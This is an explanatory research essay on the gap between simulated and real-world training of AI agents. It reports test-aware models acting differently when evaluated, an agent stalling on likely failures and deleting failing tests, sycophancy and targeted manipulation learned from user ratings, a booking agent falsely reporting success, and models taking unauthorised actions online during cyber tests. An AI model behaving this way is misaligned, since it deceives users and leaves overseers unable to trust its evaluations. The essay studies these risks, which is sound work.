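In *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trace the gap to four things: what the agent observes, which actions it can take, how the environment responds, and what earns a reward. These are the elements of a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement-learning problem, and roboticists have long used them to sort their own difficulties. Liu, Chen and colleagues argue that people who build language-model agents are now running into the same difficulties and treating them as new.

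The scheme has no separate category for tasks or users. Mathematically it doesn't need one, because the mix of tasks determines where attempts start, and a user's replies are part of how the environment responds. But a lab would fix problems with tasks and users in different ways, so the table has an extra row for each.

| Part of the gap | In a typical simulation | At work |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent sees | Clean text, mostly in English | Typing errors, badly scanned documents, other languages |
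| What it can do | A few clearly different tools | Many tools with similar names and overlapping uses |
| How the software responds | Every command succeeds at once | Timeouts, partial failures, incomplete data |
| What earns a reward | The right final result | The right result at an acceptable cost and speed |
| Which tasks arrive | Tasks that someone could write and grade | Whatever the company needs that week |
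| How users behave | Clear and cooperative | Vague, impatient, sometimes wrong |

The paper's main example, taken from another group's experiments, belongs in the first row. A user makes a request in Chinese, and the model picks the right tool but enters a Chinese value where the software expects an English one. GPT-5's error rate was 13.5% for English requests and 28.5% for Chinese ones. Qwen3-Next-80B's was 5.5% for English and 46.5% for Chinese. Both models made fewer errors in Igbo than in Chinese, even though Igbo has far less text online, so poor comprehension is unlikely to be the main cause. A lab could probably fix this by adding such requests to its training tasks. The paper is a research agenda and doesn't measure how much each part contributes to the total loss.

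### Customers who are too easy

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, isolated the effect of simulating the customer (the last row of the table). They ran the customer-service test τ-bench with the same agent (GPT-5.2), software and 165 tasks, and changed only who played the customer. In one condition, 451 people played customers from written instructions, and in each of the others, one of 31 language models did.

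The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time when the users were people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models that played the user, and reached 77.8% with the easiest one. Replacing people with a model therefore raised its score by up to 14 points.

The simulated customers were wordy, polite and well prepared. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o was polite three times as often. A simulated customer might open with her full name, email address, order number and purchase date, where a person would just say she needed help with a return. An agent that practises on such customers rarely has to ask for anything. More capable models were not reliably more realistic. In a small test on 50 tasks, a simulator's overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point scale when its prompt explained how people differ from models.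 The people were also following a script with nothing at stake, so real customers may differ from the simulated ones even more.

Zhou and colleagues also compared the verdicts of the benchmark's grader, which checks the final state of the database, with those of the people who had played the customers. These people rated 70.6% of the attempts that failed the grader's check as successful, and about 67% of those that passed as fully successful. The grader's verdict therefore barely predicted the customer's, and an agent trained against this grader would not be learning to satisfy customers. The customers aren't necessarily right, since someone may be delighted with a refund that the company's policy forbids. Auditors have also found mistakes in this version of the benchmark.

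### Training with simulated users, testing with real ones

Those results concern testing, but Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, measured what happens when an assistant trains in simulation and then talks with people. They used GRPO to train copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, changing only the simulated user. One simulated user was a 14-billion-parameter model instructed to play a user, and another was the same model fine-tuned on real people's messages from WildChat. Two judge models scored each conversation.

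Afterwards, 283 people worked on blog posts, stories and personal statements with two assistants side by side. They picked the better reply at each turn, for at least five turns. A win rate of 50% means people had no preference.

| Assistant | Score with the role-playing simulator | Score with the fine-tuned simulator | Win rate with people against the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.5 | 60.9 | – |
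| Trained with the role-playing simulator | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

The assistant trained with the role-playing simulator gained 20 points in its own simulation but showed no measurable improvement with people. A lab that looked only at the first column would have thought the two training runs equally good. Testing both assistants with the other simulator revealed the difference and costs far less than a study with 283 people.

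On a benchmark built from real requests, using a larger role-playing simulator did not significantly improve the assistants trained with it. But increasing the fine-tuned simulator from 14 to 32 billion parameters raised the trained assistant's win rate over the original from 68.4% to 75.0%. A lab therefore seems to need records of real users to simulate them realistically, so it can't replace live data entirely with simulation.

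The choice of simulated user made no significant difference for mathematics and coding. These tasks tend to have a correct answer, so success depends mainly on solving the problem. This fits how Cursor divides the work between simulation and live use.

Suh and colleagues tested only small assistants, and their tests with people covered only writing tasks. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* describes some evidence on the other side from UserRL, a system that trained a mid-sized open model on simulated users in tasks such as travel planning and persuasion. The model overtook proprietary ones, and according to the survey, tests with real people confirmed the result. Simulated users can evidently teach a model something, but a high score with them is poor evidence of what it has learned.

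### Better at one environment, worse at the others

Barnett and colleagues' "GPT-3 moment" depends on skills carrying over from a model's training environments to new ones. In January 2026, *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, by Liu, Guan and colleagues at Meta and several universities, tested this on a small scale. The researchers gave a Llama model with 8 billion parameters supervised examples from three text environments, then trained it with GRPO in one environment at a time. Two of the environments, ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, involve similar actions in a home and a laboratory. The other two were WebShop and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The table gives success rates, averaged over the later part of training and three repetitions.

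| Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 21.9% | 38.3% | 14.1% | 18.0% |
| ALFWorld | 82.5% | 30.5% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| WebShop | 17.0% | 67.0% | 9.0% | 13.8% |
| Sokoban | 20.0% | 34.0% | 49.8% | 13.0% |
| ScienceWorld | 19.8% | 35.8% | 12.0% | 38.2% |

Each model improved by 20 to 61 points in the environment it was trained in, but all 12 scores in the other environments fell, by about 4 points on average. Similarity between environments didn't help, since training on household tasks lowered scores on laboratory work more than training on an abstract puzzle did.

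The researchers noticed that the less harmful environments tended to show the agent more text at each step and require longer plans. With only four environments, many other properties would fit the same ranking, so they tested the effect of more text directly. In half of the training attempts, they added irrelevant details to what the agent saw, such as the colour of a wall. The model trained in WebShop then scored 25.8% in ALFWorld instead of 17.0%, and its combined score in the three other environments rose by a third. For models trained in ALFWorld and Sokoban, the combined score rose by only 7% and 6%. The added details mostly limited the damage, since eight of the nine results were still below the starting point.

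Training a model on supervised examples first also protected some skills, but it made skills outside those examples more fragile. Later training in Sokoban cut the WebShop success rate by 56% in a model without supervised training and by 11% in a model with it. After training in WebShop, the model without supervised training was as good at Sokoban as before, while the model with it, which had seen no Sokoban examples, lost about a third of its Sokoban success rate. Step-by-step reasoning during training also helped to preserve skills in unseen environments.

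These results don't contradict Barnett and colleagues' prediction, because training on a single environment is the narrowest training possible. All four environments are also simulations, so the experiment doesn't measure transfer to real work. To find out whether training on a wider range of environments turns these losses into gains, researchers would have to train separate models on 10, 100 and 1,000 environments, giving each model the same total number of attempts. Until then, a lab has reason to worry that training a model on each new batch of environments will weaken the skills that the batch doesn't cover.

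### Why robots walk better than they grasp

Roboticists have the longest experience of moving policies from simulators to the real world. They usually use domain randomisation, which trains a policy in thousands of copies of the simulator that differ in properties such as friction, weight, lighting and camera angle. A policy that works in all of them can't depend on any one value, so it should be able to handle the real world as one more variation.

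*What Matters for Sim-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the number of variations can matter. The researchers trained a four-legged robot to walk in either 128 or 8,192 randomised environments. The two policies did about equally well in simulation, but on the real robot, the one trained in 128 environments was less stable and scored much lower. As with Suh and colleagues' assistants, the problem did not show up in the simulated score.

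Walking suits this approach because simulators model a robot's legs and the ground fairly accurately. They model contact between a gripper and an object less accurately, and robots that handle objects usually rely on cameras, whose images differ from rendered ones. In one study, As and colleagues trained a robot arm with varied lighting and camera positions. The arm could find and approach a real cube but often failed to grasp and lift it.

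Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) report an even larger loss in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models*. Their robot model, trained only in simulation to pick up objects and put them in place, succeeded in 6.3% of real trials. Randomising the scenery heavily, with 21 table textures and 21 backgrounds, gave a success rate of just 10.9%, whereas training the model to imitate a few dozen real demonstrations gave 71.9%. Varied scenery evidently couldn't make up for the missing real data. The simulator wasn't very realistic, though, and Shi and colleagues cite other work in which policies transferred directly from simulation to real objects after much larger and more varied training.

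### Mixing simulated and real practice

A lab doesn't have to choose between the two kinds of data. Shi and colleagues' own method begins with imitation of 20 to 50 real demonstrations and 1,000 simulated ones per task. The model then practises in simulation, with a training objective that keeps part of its attention on the real data:

total loss = reinforcement-learning loss in simulation + β × imitation loss on real demonstrations

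β sets the strength of the second term, which penalises the model for drifting away from actions that work on the real robot. The table gives average real-world success on four tabletop tasks for two robot models, OpenVLA and π0.5.

| Training | OpenVLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of real demonstrations | 9.1% | 26.7% |
| Imitation of real and simulated demonstrations | 40.0% | 45.9% |
| The same, then practice in simulation tied to real data | 64.0% | 66.1% |

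On the pick-and-place task, π0.5 reached a success rate of 81.3% with the full method. Training in simulation alone was nearly useless for this task, but adding it to real demonstrations raised the success rate by about nine points. That gain could be due to chance, because the researchers trained only one model per condition and ran 64 trials of the task. The average gains across all four tasks are much larger and appear in both models.

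Another approach is to train a robot in simulation and then continue reinforcement learning on the real machine. The robot may then lose skills it learned in simulation. Suppose a small race car has learned to park in simulation, but its value function overestimates late braking because the simulated tyres grip too well. The real car brakes late and overshoots, which puts it in situations where the value function is even less accurate. The next update pushes the policy towards the actions the function overestimates there, and after a few rounds the car may park worse than it did before any real practice.

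As and colleagues ran more than 100 training runs on a robot arm, a four-legged robot and such a car to find out what prevents this. The most important change was to update the policy only once for every 20 updates of the value function, and by smaller amounts, so that errors in the value function are corrected before they affect the policy. Without this change, none of the three robots improved. The car and the four-legged robot also needed to collect some real data before the first update, and all three learned faster when the researchers reused data from earlier runs. With these changes, the arm lifted the cube almost every time after about ten minutes of training, though a person still had to reset the scene after each attempt.

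A third method, SimDist, learns in simulation to interpret camera images, predict what each action will do, and judge how promising a situation is. On the real robot, it updates only the predictions, because the rest should carry over. Levy, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026) argue in *Simulation Distillation* that the judgements can stay fixed because they only have to rank situations correctly. A peg halfway into its hole is closer to success than a peg on the floor, whatever the friction. But friction affects how far the peg moves when the gripper pushes it, so the robot has to relearn that.

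With 15 to 30 minutes of real data, SimDist typically scored about twice as high as any other method on four tasks: inserting a peg, attaching a table leg, walking over a slippery slope and walking over foam. The last two tasks show that walking policies also need real data when the ground is unlike anything in the simulator. When Levy and colleagues let the image interpretation change as well, the robot never succeeded, because its judgements were frozen and no longer matched the way it interpreted images.

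The robot needed few minutes of real-world practice because it had so many simulated attempts to learn from. The simulated practice had to be broad and include failures. In tests inside the simulator, the robot's success rate at inserting the peg fell from 90% to 6% when it trained on a tenth of the data, and to 10% when the data contained only an expert's attempts.

Physical Intelligence's Recap shows that robots can also improve without a simulator if a company has enough demonstrations and people to score the attempts. Where a good simulator exists, these experiments support splitting the training between simulation and the real world. In DreamGym's results, a little practice in the target environment made simulated practice more valuable, which suggests that the same split may suit software agents. An accounting agent could learn in simulation that reconciled books are better than unreconciled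 ones, and learn from a company's own work how its suppliers and approval system respond.

### What can be copied and what can't

Software agents' environments are easier to reproduce accurately than robots', because engineers can copy a program exactly but can only estimate physical properties such as the friction of a real floor. When an agent trains on a repository in a container, the software can respond almost exactly as it would in real work. The match is worse for commercial products, whose owners don't release the code, and this has helped to slow progress in computer use.

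With simulated users, by contrast, fine-tuning the simulator worked better than randomising it in one study. Domain randomisation works if the real value lies within the simulated range. An engineer knows which values to vary and can measure roughly where they lie, but nobody has a similar list for people. Suh and colleagues tried a simple version by giving the role-playing simulator random personalities, such as an impatient user who wants short answers, along with other changes. This helped, but assistants trained with the fine-tuned simulator still did better.

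People also change their behavior in response to the agent. If an assistant starts asking more questions, some users will write fuller requests and others will give up on it. A simulator fitted to conversations with an earlier assistant can't show this. Suh and colleagues' simulator imitates WildChat users, who were talking to much older assistants. The researchers note that a simulator has to stay realistic as the assistant being trained changes.

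How much skill an agent is likely to lose when it moves from simulation to real work depends on the job. The loss should be small for repairing a program with good tests and much larger for settling a dispute with an angry customer, even if both simulations use perfect copies of the same software.

### Models that notice they are in a simulation

Unlike a walking policy, which has no concept of a simulator, a language model has been trained on a great deal of text about software tests and AI evaluations. It can recognize the differences listed earlier, such as customers who are never rude or a network that never fails. Cassano gave the example of Composer, which tries some tricks only when it detects a fake environment.

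Training may make models better at recognising tests. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, reported that signs of test awareness had risen from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run. Such figures depend on what the model writes in its reasoning, so they miss cases where it recognises a test but doesn't mention it. They could also rise because the model has started to mention tests more often.

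Models can behave differently when they recognise a test. OpenAI and Apollo found that models were less likely to break rules covertly when they believed they were being tested. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes behaved worse when researchers suppressed its internal signs of recognising a test.

An agent that gets better at recognising simulations can appear more honest to a lab without behaving any better in real work. Suppose a coding agent deletes a failing test instead of fixing the program in 10% of real tasks, but never does so when it recognises a simulation. If it recognises 80% of simulations and treats the rest as real work, the lab will see it delete tests in 0.2 × 10% = 2% of simulated tasks. If further training teaches it to recognise 95% of simulations, the figure falls to 0.5%. The lab might conclude that the agent has become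 four times as honest, although it still deletes failing tests in 10% of real tasks.

Composer's tricks instead make the model look worse in simulation than it is with users. A lab comparing two simulated scores therefore can't correct for awareness by assuming the real figure is always higher, or always lower.

Training in simulation reinforces whatever worked in a setting that the model may recognise as artificial, so the model may learn behaviour that it uses only in such settings. If a shortcut earns rewards there, the model may learn to use it everywhere or only in simulations, and its simulated score would be the same in both cases. Good habits can be just as narrow. An agent might learn to double-check its work in environments that look like training, but skip the check in a real office where nothing resembles a grader.

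Labs can make their simulations harder to recognise, as Cursor tries to do with its virtual machines. If the model then says less often that it suspects it is in a simulation, it may have been fooled, or it may just have stopped writing down its suspicions. Comparing how often the same behaviour occurs in simulation and in logs of real use would be a more reliable check, provided that the logs show what the agent did and the company is allowed to inspect them.

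## Whether real use gives a signal that can be trusted and may be used

An agent that trains on real work doesn't have to adapt from a simulation to real use, because it learns with the same software and people it will go on working with. But its reward depends on people who may prefer an answer that is bad for them, and the records of its work often belong to a customer. The lab also has to review a model that keeps changing.

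### The update that flattered its users

In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT that was markedly sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI published its explanation a week later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI trains its chat models on a weighted mixture of reward signals, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this signal and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. For example, suppose the main reward gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. The honest reply scores higher overall as long as the ratings make up less than a third of the total weight. Above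 a third, the flattering reply scores higher, although neither reward has changed.

Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment and published no experiment that removed only the ratings, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery the ratings caused.

The update passed OpenAI's automatic pre-launch tests, but none of them measured sycophancy. Users in an A/B test liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the test results and released it. The A/B test was a poor check for sycophancy because it also counted thumbs-up ratings and users' preferences, and a model that has learned to win approval will score well on those.

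OpenAI withdrew the update within days. In its first statement, quoted in a post on its forum under the title *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. It has since committed to blocking a launch over a model's behaviour even when A/B test results look good.

### Hearts and thumbs

Meta has deliberately trained on user approval. Users of its Meta AI chatbot can give a reply a heart. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training a model to predict which replies would get a heart, then using its predictions as a reward alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, a small weight on the heart reward raised the rate of hearts by 9.7%, and a larger weight raised it by 28%. Users normally give hearts to about 0.1% of replies, so the larger weight produced roughly 13 hearts per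 10,000 replies instead of 10.

Hearts carry some information, since new users who gave more of them were more likely to be active in their second week. But the larger weight also lowered the model's helpfulness score more. When the researchers optimized too strongly for hearts, the model began ending its replies with "Bye! Sending Love!", probably because people often give a heart as they end a conversation. Users also rarely react warmly to refusals, so the predictor gave correct refusals lower scores. Filtering such examples out of the predictor's training data helped only slightly.

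*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind Meta's chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team concluded that predictors of users' reactions were unsuitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. Users often gave a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to the clarifying question before it, so the predictor favoured long answers over questions. They also tended to give it at the end of a chat, where thanks and flattery are common. Meta therefore used these predictors only to help select training examples, and took its main reward from trained annotators.

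That reward could fail too. Version 12 won 70.7% of comparisons according to a reward model, yet engagement fell when real users tried it. Nie and colleagues now treat a win rate above 65% as a sign that the model has learned to score well on the reward model without appealing more to people. Seven of the eight versions Meta released to the public raised engagement, so a company can improve a product this way if it checks each version with real users. However, engagement is a narrow goal, because a version that keeps a lonely person chatting past midnight counts as an improvement.

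Real conversations also carry the model's old habits back into training. When Nie and colleagues hid all emojis from the reward model, the average number of emojis still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the model was copying the style of earlier turns in the recorded chats.

### Learning whom to manipulate

A model trained on ratings can learn worse behavior than flattery. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model had to book a trip with a tool that returned an error the user couldn't see, and it learned to say the booking had gone through. In another, users described a temptation such as drugs or theft, and rated the model highly if it encouraged them.

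Few real people would reward that, so the researchers made only some of the simulated users "gameable". When 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage them and gave everyone else sensible advice. It could tell them apart by the background information in its input. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, this model scored the same as before training.

Two obvious fixes worked poorly. Adding safety examples until they made up as much as 75% of the training data barely reduced harmful behaviour in the temptation setting, though it improved scores on standard tests. Using another model to filter harmful conversations out of the data helped more, and stopped the booking agent from lying. But the agent then learned to talk users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather, and the filter often failed to remove these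 conversations.

These experiments show what the incentive can produce, but not how often that would happen with customers, because a language model decided what the simulated users would like and Williams and colleagues chose situations where they expected trouble. They argue that the result matters if even a small minority of real users would reward harmful replies.

### When the model can't tell users apart

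In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (November 2026), Zhang, Xie and colleagues tested what happens when a model can't see which users want validation. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in conversations with simulated users whose emotional reactions supplied the reward. Between 0 and 50% of these users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. The researchers then showed the model 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was to blame. Readers had blamed the writer in half of the posts.

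The trained model told more of these writers that they were not in the wrong. For every 10 percentage points of validation-seekers in training, the rate rose by 3 to 4 points, while a model trained without them stayed where it had started. To find out whether the model had become worse at judging fault, the researchers used two measures from signal-detection theory:

discrimination = z(H) − z(F)
criterion = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

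H is the share of blameless writers whom the model endorses, and F is the share of blameworthy ones. The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Before training, H was 61% and F was 34%, which gives a discrimination of 0.69 and a criterion of 0.07. Measured with one of the two judge models, raising the share of validation-seekers from zero to 50% lowered the criterion by 0.46 and raised discrimination by 0.12. With those changes, the model would endorse about 79% of the blameless writers and about half of the blameworthy ones, so it still distinguished the two groups but endorsed both more readily.

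Asking the model for honesty did not help. When writers who were at fault asked it to tell them directly if they were wrong, its endorsement rate rose by 11 points after training, compared with 13 points for those who made no request. Such requests had barely affected the original model either. As in the experiments by Williams and colleagues, standard sycophancy tests did not detect the change.

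In further runs, Zhang and colleagues let the model see each user's goal during training. The model then endorsed at least 96% of users who wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with other users. This is similar to what Williams and colleagues had found.

A product that learns from its users could therefore go wrong in either way. A coding agent that knows nothing about the programmer may become slightly too ready to approve everyone's designs. An assistant with months of memory may learn which managers like approval and approve their plans too readily. Larger models may be more prone to the second problem. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), they are more sycophantic because they are better at inferring what a user believes.

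Both experiments used small models and simulated users. Zhang and colleagues also compared published models trained for empathy with the models they were built from. Five of the six usable empathy-trained models were more likely than the originals to endorse writers who were at fault and had asked for honesty, but they also differed from the originals in other ways.

### Rewarding results instead of reactions

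Supporters of live learning can reply that a lab doesn't have to use ratings. An airline's records show whether a ticket exists, whatever the agent told the customer, so a reward based on those records would not reward the booking agent that lied. Cursor similarly measures whether an edit stays in the codebase. Jackson and colleagues argue that if the reward truly captures what users want, a model that scores higher on it is by definition better.

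That condition is essential because, although results are harder to fake than approval, a model can still avoid the cases that count against it. Composer did this when it stalled on tasks it was likely to fail. The booking agent could do the same by talking customers out of trips that were hard to book, if the lab counted only trips that customers still wanted at the end of the conversation. To prevent this, the lab would have to record how many customers arrived wanting to travel and decide how to score those who changed their minds for good reasons.

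Some results are also just users' approval measured later. Ash, a mental health chatbot, is a test of this because its developer, Slingshot AI, wants users to come back. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict 39 kinds of user behaviour, including gaining an insight, complaining and returning within a certain number of days. They used weighted sums of these predictions to choose among possible replies, and tested the choices on simulated users first.

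Aiming directly at getting users to return achieved less than half the predicted improvement of aiming at a weighted sum of 26 behaviours, because a single reply has little visible effect on whether someone comes back next week. Aiming only at replies that users would agree with achieved 95% of that improvement, so on this measure an agent that sought agreement looked almost as good as one designed to help. Simulated users wrote shorter messages to such agents and showed fewer signs of distress, which the researchers interpret as people disclosing less rather than feeling better. Rewarding long messages, by contrast, led users to dwell on their problems.

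The weighted sum of 26 behaviours avoided these failures in simulation. When the company trained a model on it and tested the model with real users, significantly more of them came back, and markers of therapeutic progress also improved. This is the best evidence here that a lab can correct the signal from real use, and the correction relied on simulation. The simulator had correctly predicted the direction of 86% of the changes that were significant both in simulation and in earlier live experiments. But the company evaluated its own product, and it didn't measure symptoms in this test because too few users fill in questionnaires.

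Models can also exploit simulated graders, though in a different way. The people Barber and Denain interviewed said resistance to reward hacking was the most important quality of an environment, even though models had become less likely to cheat over the previous year. A lab can at least run a doubtful grader many times and inspect what the model does before any customer uses the model.

### Who may train on the records

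A lab can train on a signal from real use only if it is allowed to, however reliable the signal is. The table gives the usual terms of three large providers at the end of 2025.

| Company | Training on consumers' chats | How long it keeps those chats | Training on business customers' data |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | On unless the user opts out | Until the user deletes them, then normally up to 30 days | Only if the customer opts in |
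| Anthropic | On if the user leaves the setting on | Up to 5 years with the setting on, 30 days with it off | Only if the customer agrees |
| Google (Gemini) | On unless the user turns off saved activity | 18 months by default, up to 3 years for chats that human reviewers have seen | Only if the customer agrees |

Companies can change such terms quickly. Until August 2025, Anthropic did not normally train on consumers' chats. It then asked users to choose whether to allow it, with the switch already set to "on".

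The terms make it easier for companies to collect users' approval than evidence of whether the model's work succeeded. If a consumer who had opted out of training rated a reply, OpenAI could still train on the whole conversation. It could not train on an unrated chat in which that consumer fixed the model's mistake, although that chat might have been more useful for training.

Firms' records are the most valuable because they show long tasks, colleagues' corrections and eventual results. Firms keep them out of training for good reasons. An accountant's files contain her own secrets and those of clients who never agreed to such use, and a model trained on them might repeat a price or a salary to a competitor. Employees may also object, as Meta's did when the company recorded their work, and European data protection law may support their objection.

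Consent can also cover one use and not another. Ash's users opted in to research on their conversations, with identifying details removed. The company relied on a separate permission, its general terms of service, to assign them to experiments. A company that trains on live use needs permission for both, because it studies people's conversations and tries new versions of the model on those people.

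### Keeping one customer's secrets from the next

A developer could train a separate set of added weights for each customer, such as the small adapters used in the CLaaS experiment. Nothing the model learned from one firm would then reach another, so firms would have much less to fear from competitors. Jackson and colleagues are already exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. However, the developer would lose the pooled experience that makes live learning practical for Cursor, and few firms have enough cases of their own to replace it. Separate weights also don't protect people within the firm, since a junior clerk might learn her manager's salary from the adapter.

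Differential privacy offers a way to pool records while limiting what the model can reveal about any one of them. In its simplest form, it requires that for every possible result of training,

P(result with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(result without the record)

and the same with the two sides exchanged. If ε is 1, adding one record can make any result at most 2.7 times as likely. Developers achieve this by limiting each record's influence on an update and adding random noise.

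The guarantee prevents a model from learning much of what an agent would need to know about a particular firm. If training would have produced almost the same model without a firm's records, the model can't have learned that this firm's main supplier ignores emails. It can still learn habits that appear in thousands of firms, such as reconciling accounts before closing the books. A developer could therefore train the shared model on pooled records under this guarantee and keep each firm's facts in an adapter or in notes outside the weights.

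Companies can also share what they know without handing over records. Barber and Denain say that software makers understand the unusual cases in their own products better than anyone, and think it likely that partners such as Shopify and Benchling help labs build environments or tasks. Model developers with their own products, including Cursor, can turn what users do into training tasks. For example, a builder could use a recurring failure with refunds to create a task with an invented shop, invented customers and the same difficulty. This preserves some of the value of real use in simulation, but the builder still needs permission to look at the original failure.

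### A new version before the review is finished

Safety reviews usually assume that the model tested is the model users will get. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that developers' policies typically schedule tests of dangerous capabilities before deployment, during training and after deployment. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI has committed under EU rules to consider at least every six months whether its reports on its most capable models need updating, and to revise them if further training changes what a model can do. A developer that released a new version every five hours would release about 876 in six months. Hardly any of these versions would noticeably change the model's abilities on their own, but together they might.

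Automatic regression tests like the ones Cursor runs before each release are good at catching sudden damage but bad at catching slow drift. Suppose an agent warns users about dangerous commands in 90% of 1,000 test cases, and each release lowers the true rate by 0.1 percentage points. Chance alone makes two versions differ by about 1.3 points, so comparing each version with the previous one would not reveal the decline. After a month and 144 releases, the rate would have fallen by about 14 points. The developer can catch this by comparing each version with a fixed one, such as the last version people fully reviewed. The decline would then exceed twice the chance variation after about 27 releases, or less than six days.

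Staged release, in which a new version goes to a small share of users first, can catch faults that are too rare to show up reliably in a test set. If a fault affects one request in 10,000, a test with 1,000 cases will miss it about 90% of the time. If Cursor sent 1% of its Tab model's requests to a new version for an hour, the fault would appear about 17 times. But someone has to recognise it as a fault, and users may not. The users the booking agent lied to, for example, were satisfied at the time.

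Rolling back a faulty model also takes time. OpenAI began releasing the flattering GPT-4o on a Thursday, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and started the full rollback on Monday. On a five-hour cycle, about 19 more versions would have been released between Thursday and Monday, each trained partly on conversations with earlier flattering versions. The developer would have to return to the weights from before the fault, discard those conversations and lose whatever else the later versions had learned. Restoring the weights also can't undo an email the agent has sent or the effects of advice someone has already followed.

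The GPT-4o episode also suggests that automatic tests aren't enough, since the only warning came from people who had spent time talking to the model. No team can do that kind of review properly every five hours. A developer could instead release small updates once they pass automatic tests, and require a full human review every few weeks or whenever the model differs too much from the last reviewed version. But OpenAI concluded from the episode that no launch is small, which is a reason against releasing many updates without human review.

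Outside reviewers would also have trouble detecting the harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues found that it showed up mainly on inputs like those used in training, which only the developer has. For a model trained on live use, those inputs are customers' conversations, which privacy rules would keep reviewers from seeing.

### Simulated training is not sealed off

Training in simulation may not fully avoid these problems. It lets a lab finish training and test the model before releasing it, but several incidents in 2026 showed that models can affect the outside world long before release. All the incidents described here took place in tests of cyber skills.

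On 30 July, Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three cases. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that an outside company's test environment was meant to be closed, but a faulty configuration let the models reach the internet. Anthropic had deliberately turned off the models' cyber safeguards for the tests. A few days later, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during the institute's own testing, in which it had deliberately been given internet access.

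The earliest of the three cases dated from April and went unnoticed for about three months, according to a letter to Anthropic from Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress, which cites the company's account. Anthropic began searching its test records only after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The letter says Mythos 5 correctly reasoned that publishing a software package would be a real attack if its environment were real, but then wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation. A model that has learned to expect simulations can evidently mistake the real world for one.

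In OpenAI's failure, an unreleased model reached external systems during internal testing. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company tightened the isolation, network access and permissions of its research systems in August, and paused its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while it strengthened safeguards. It restarted the run on 28 August. Anthropic suspended some of its testing, then resumed it with new rules for outside testers and closer monitoring. It also moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*.

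These models were attempting to break into systems, with their safeguards off, so the incidents are weak evidence of how dangerous it is to practise in a copied spreadsheet. But they do weaken the assumption that a fixed model is well understood. Anthropic admits in its assessment of the incidents that its audits before release had not led it to expect misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for such behaviour, including a hacking exercise that can't be solved within the permitted limits. It is also repairing or removing some of its own simulated training environments because they reward misconduct.

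In September, OpenAI called for developers to make safety cases before large training runs. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. To make this argument before training, a developer must justify the planned environments, graders and isolation as well as the resulting model. For a run in simulation, the developer can list these in advance. With live learning, the tasks and users keep changing after the safety case is made, so the developer would have to set limits in it on how far the model may change and name who stops the updates if the model exceeds them.
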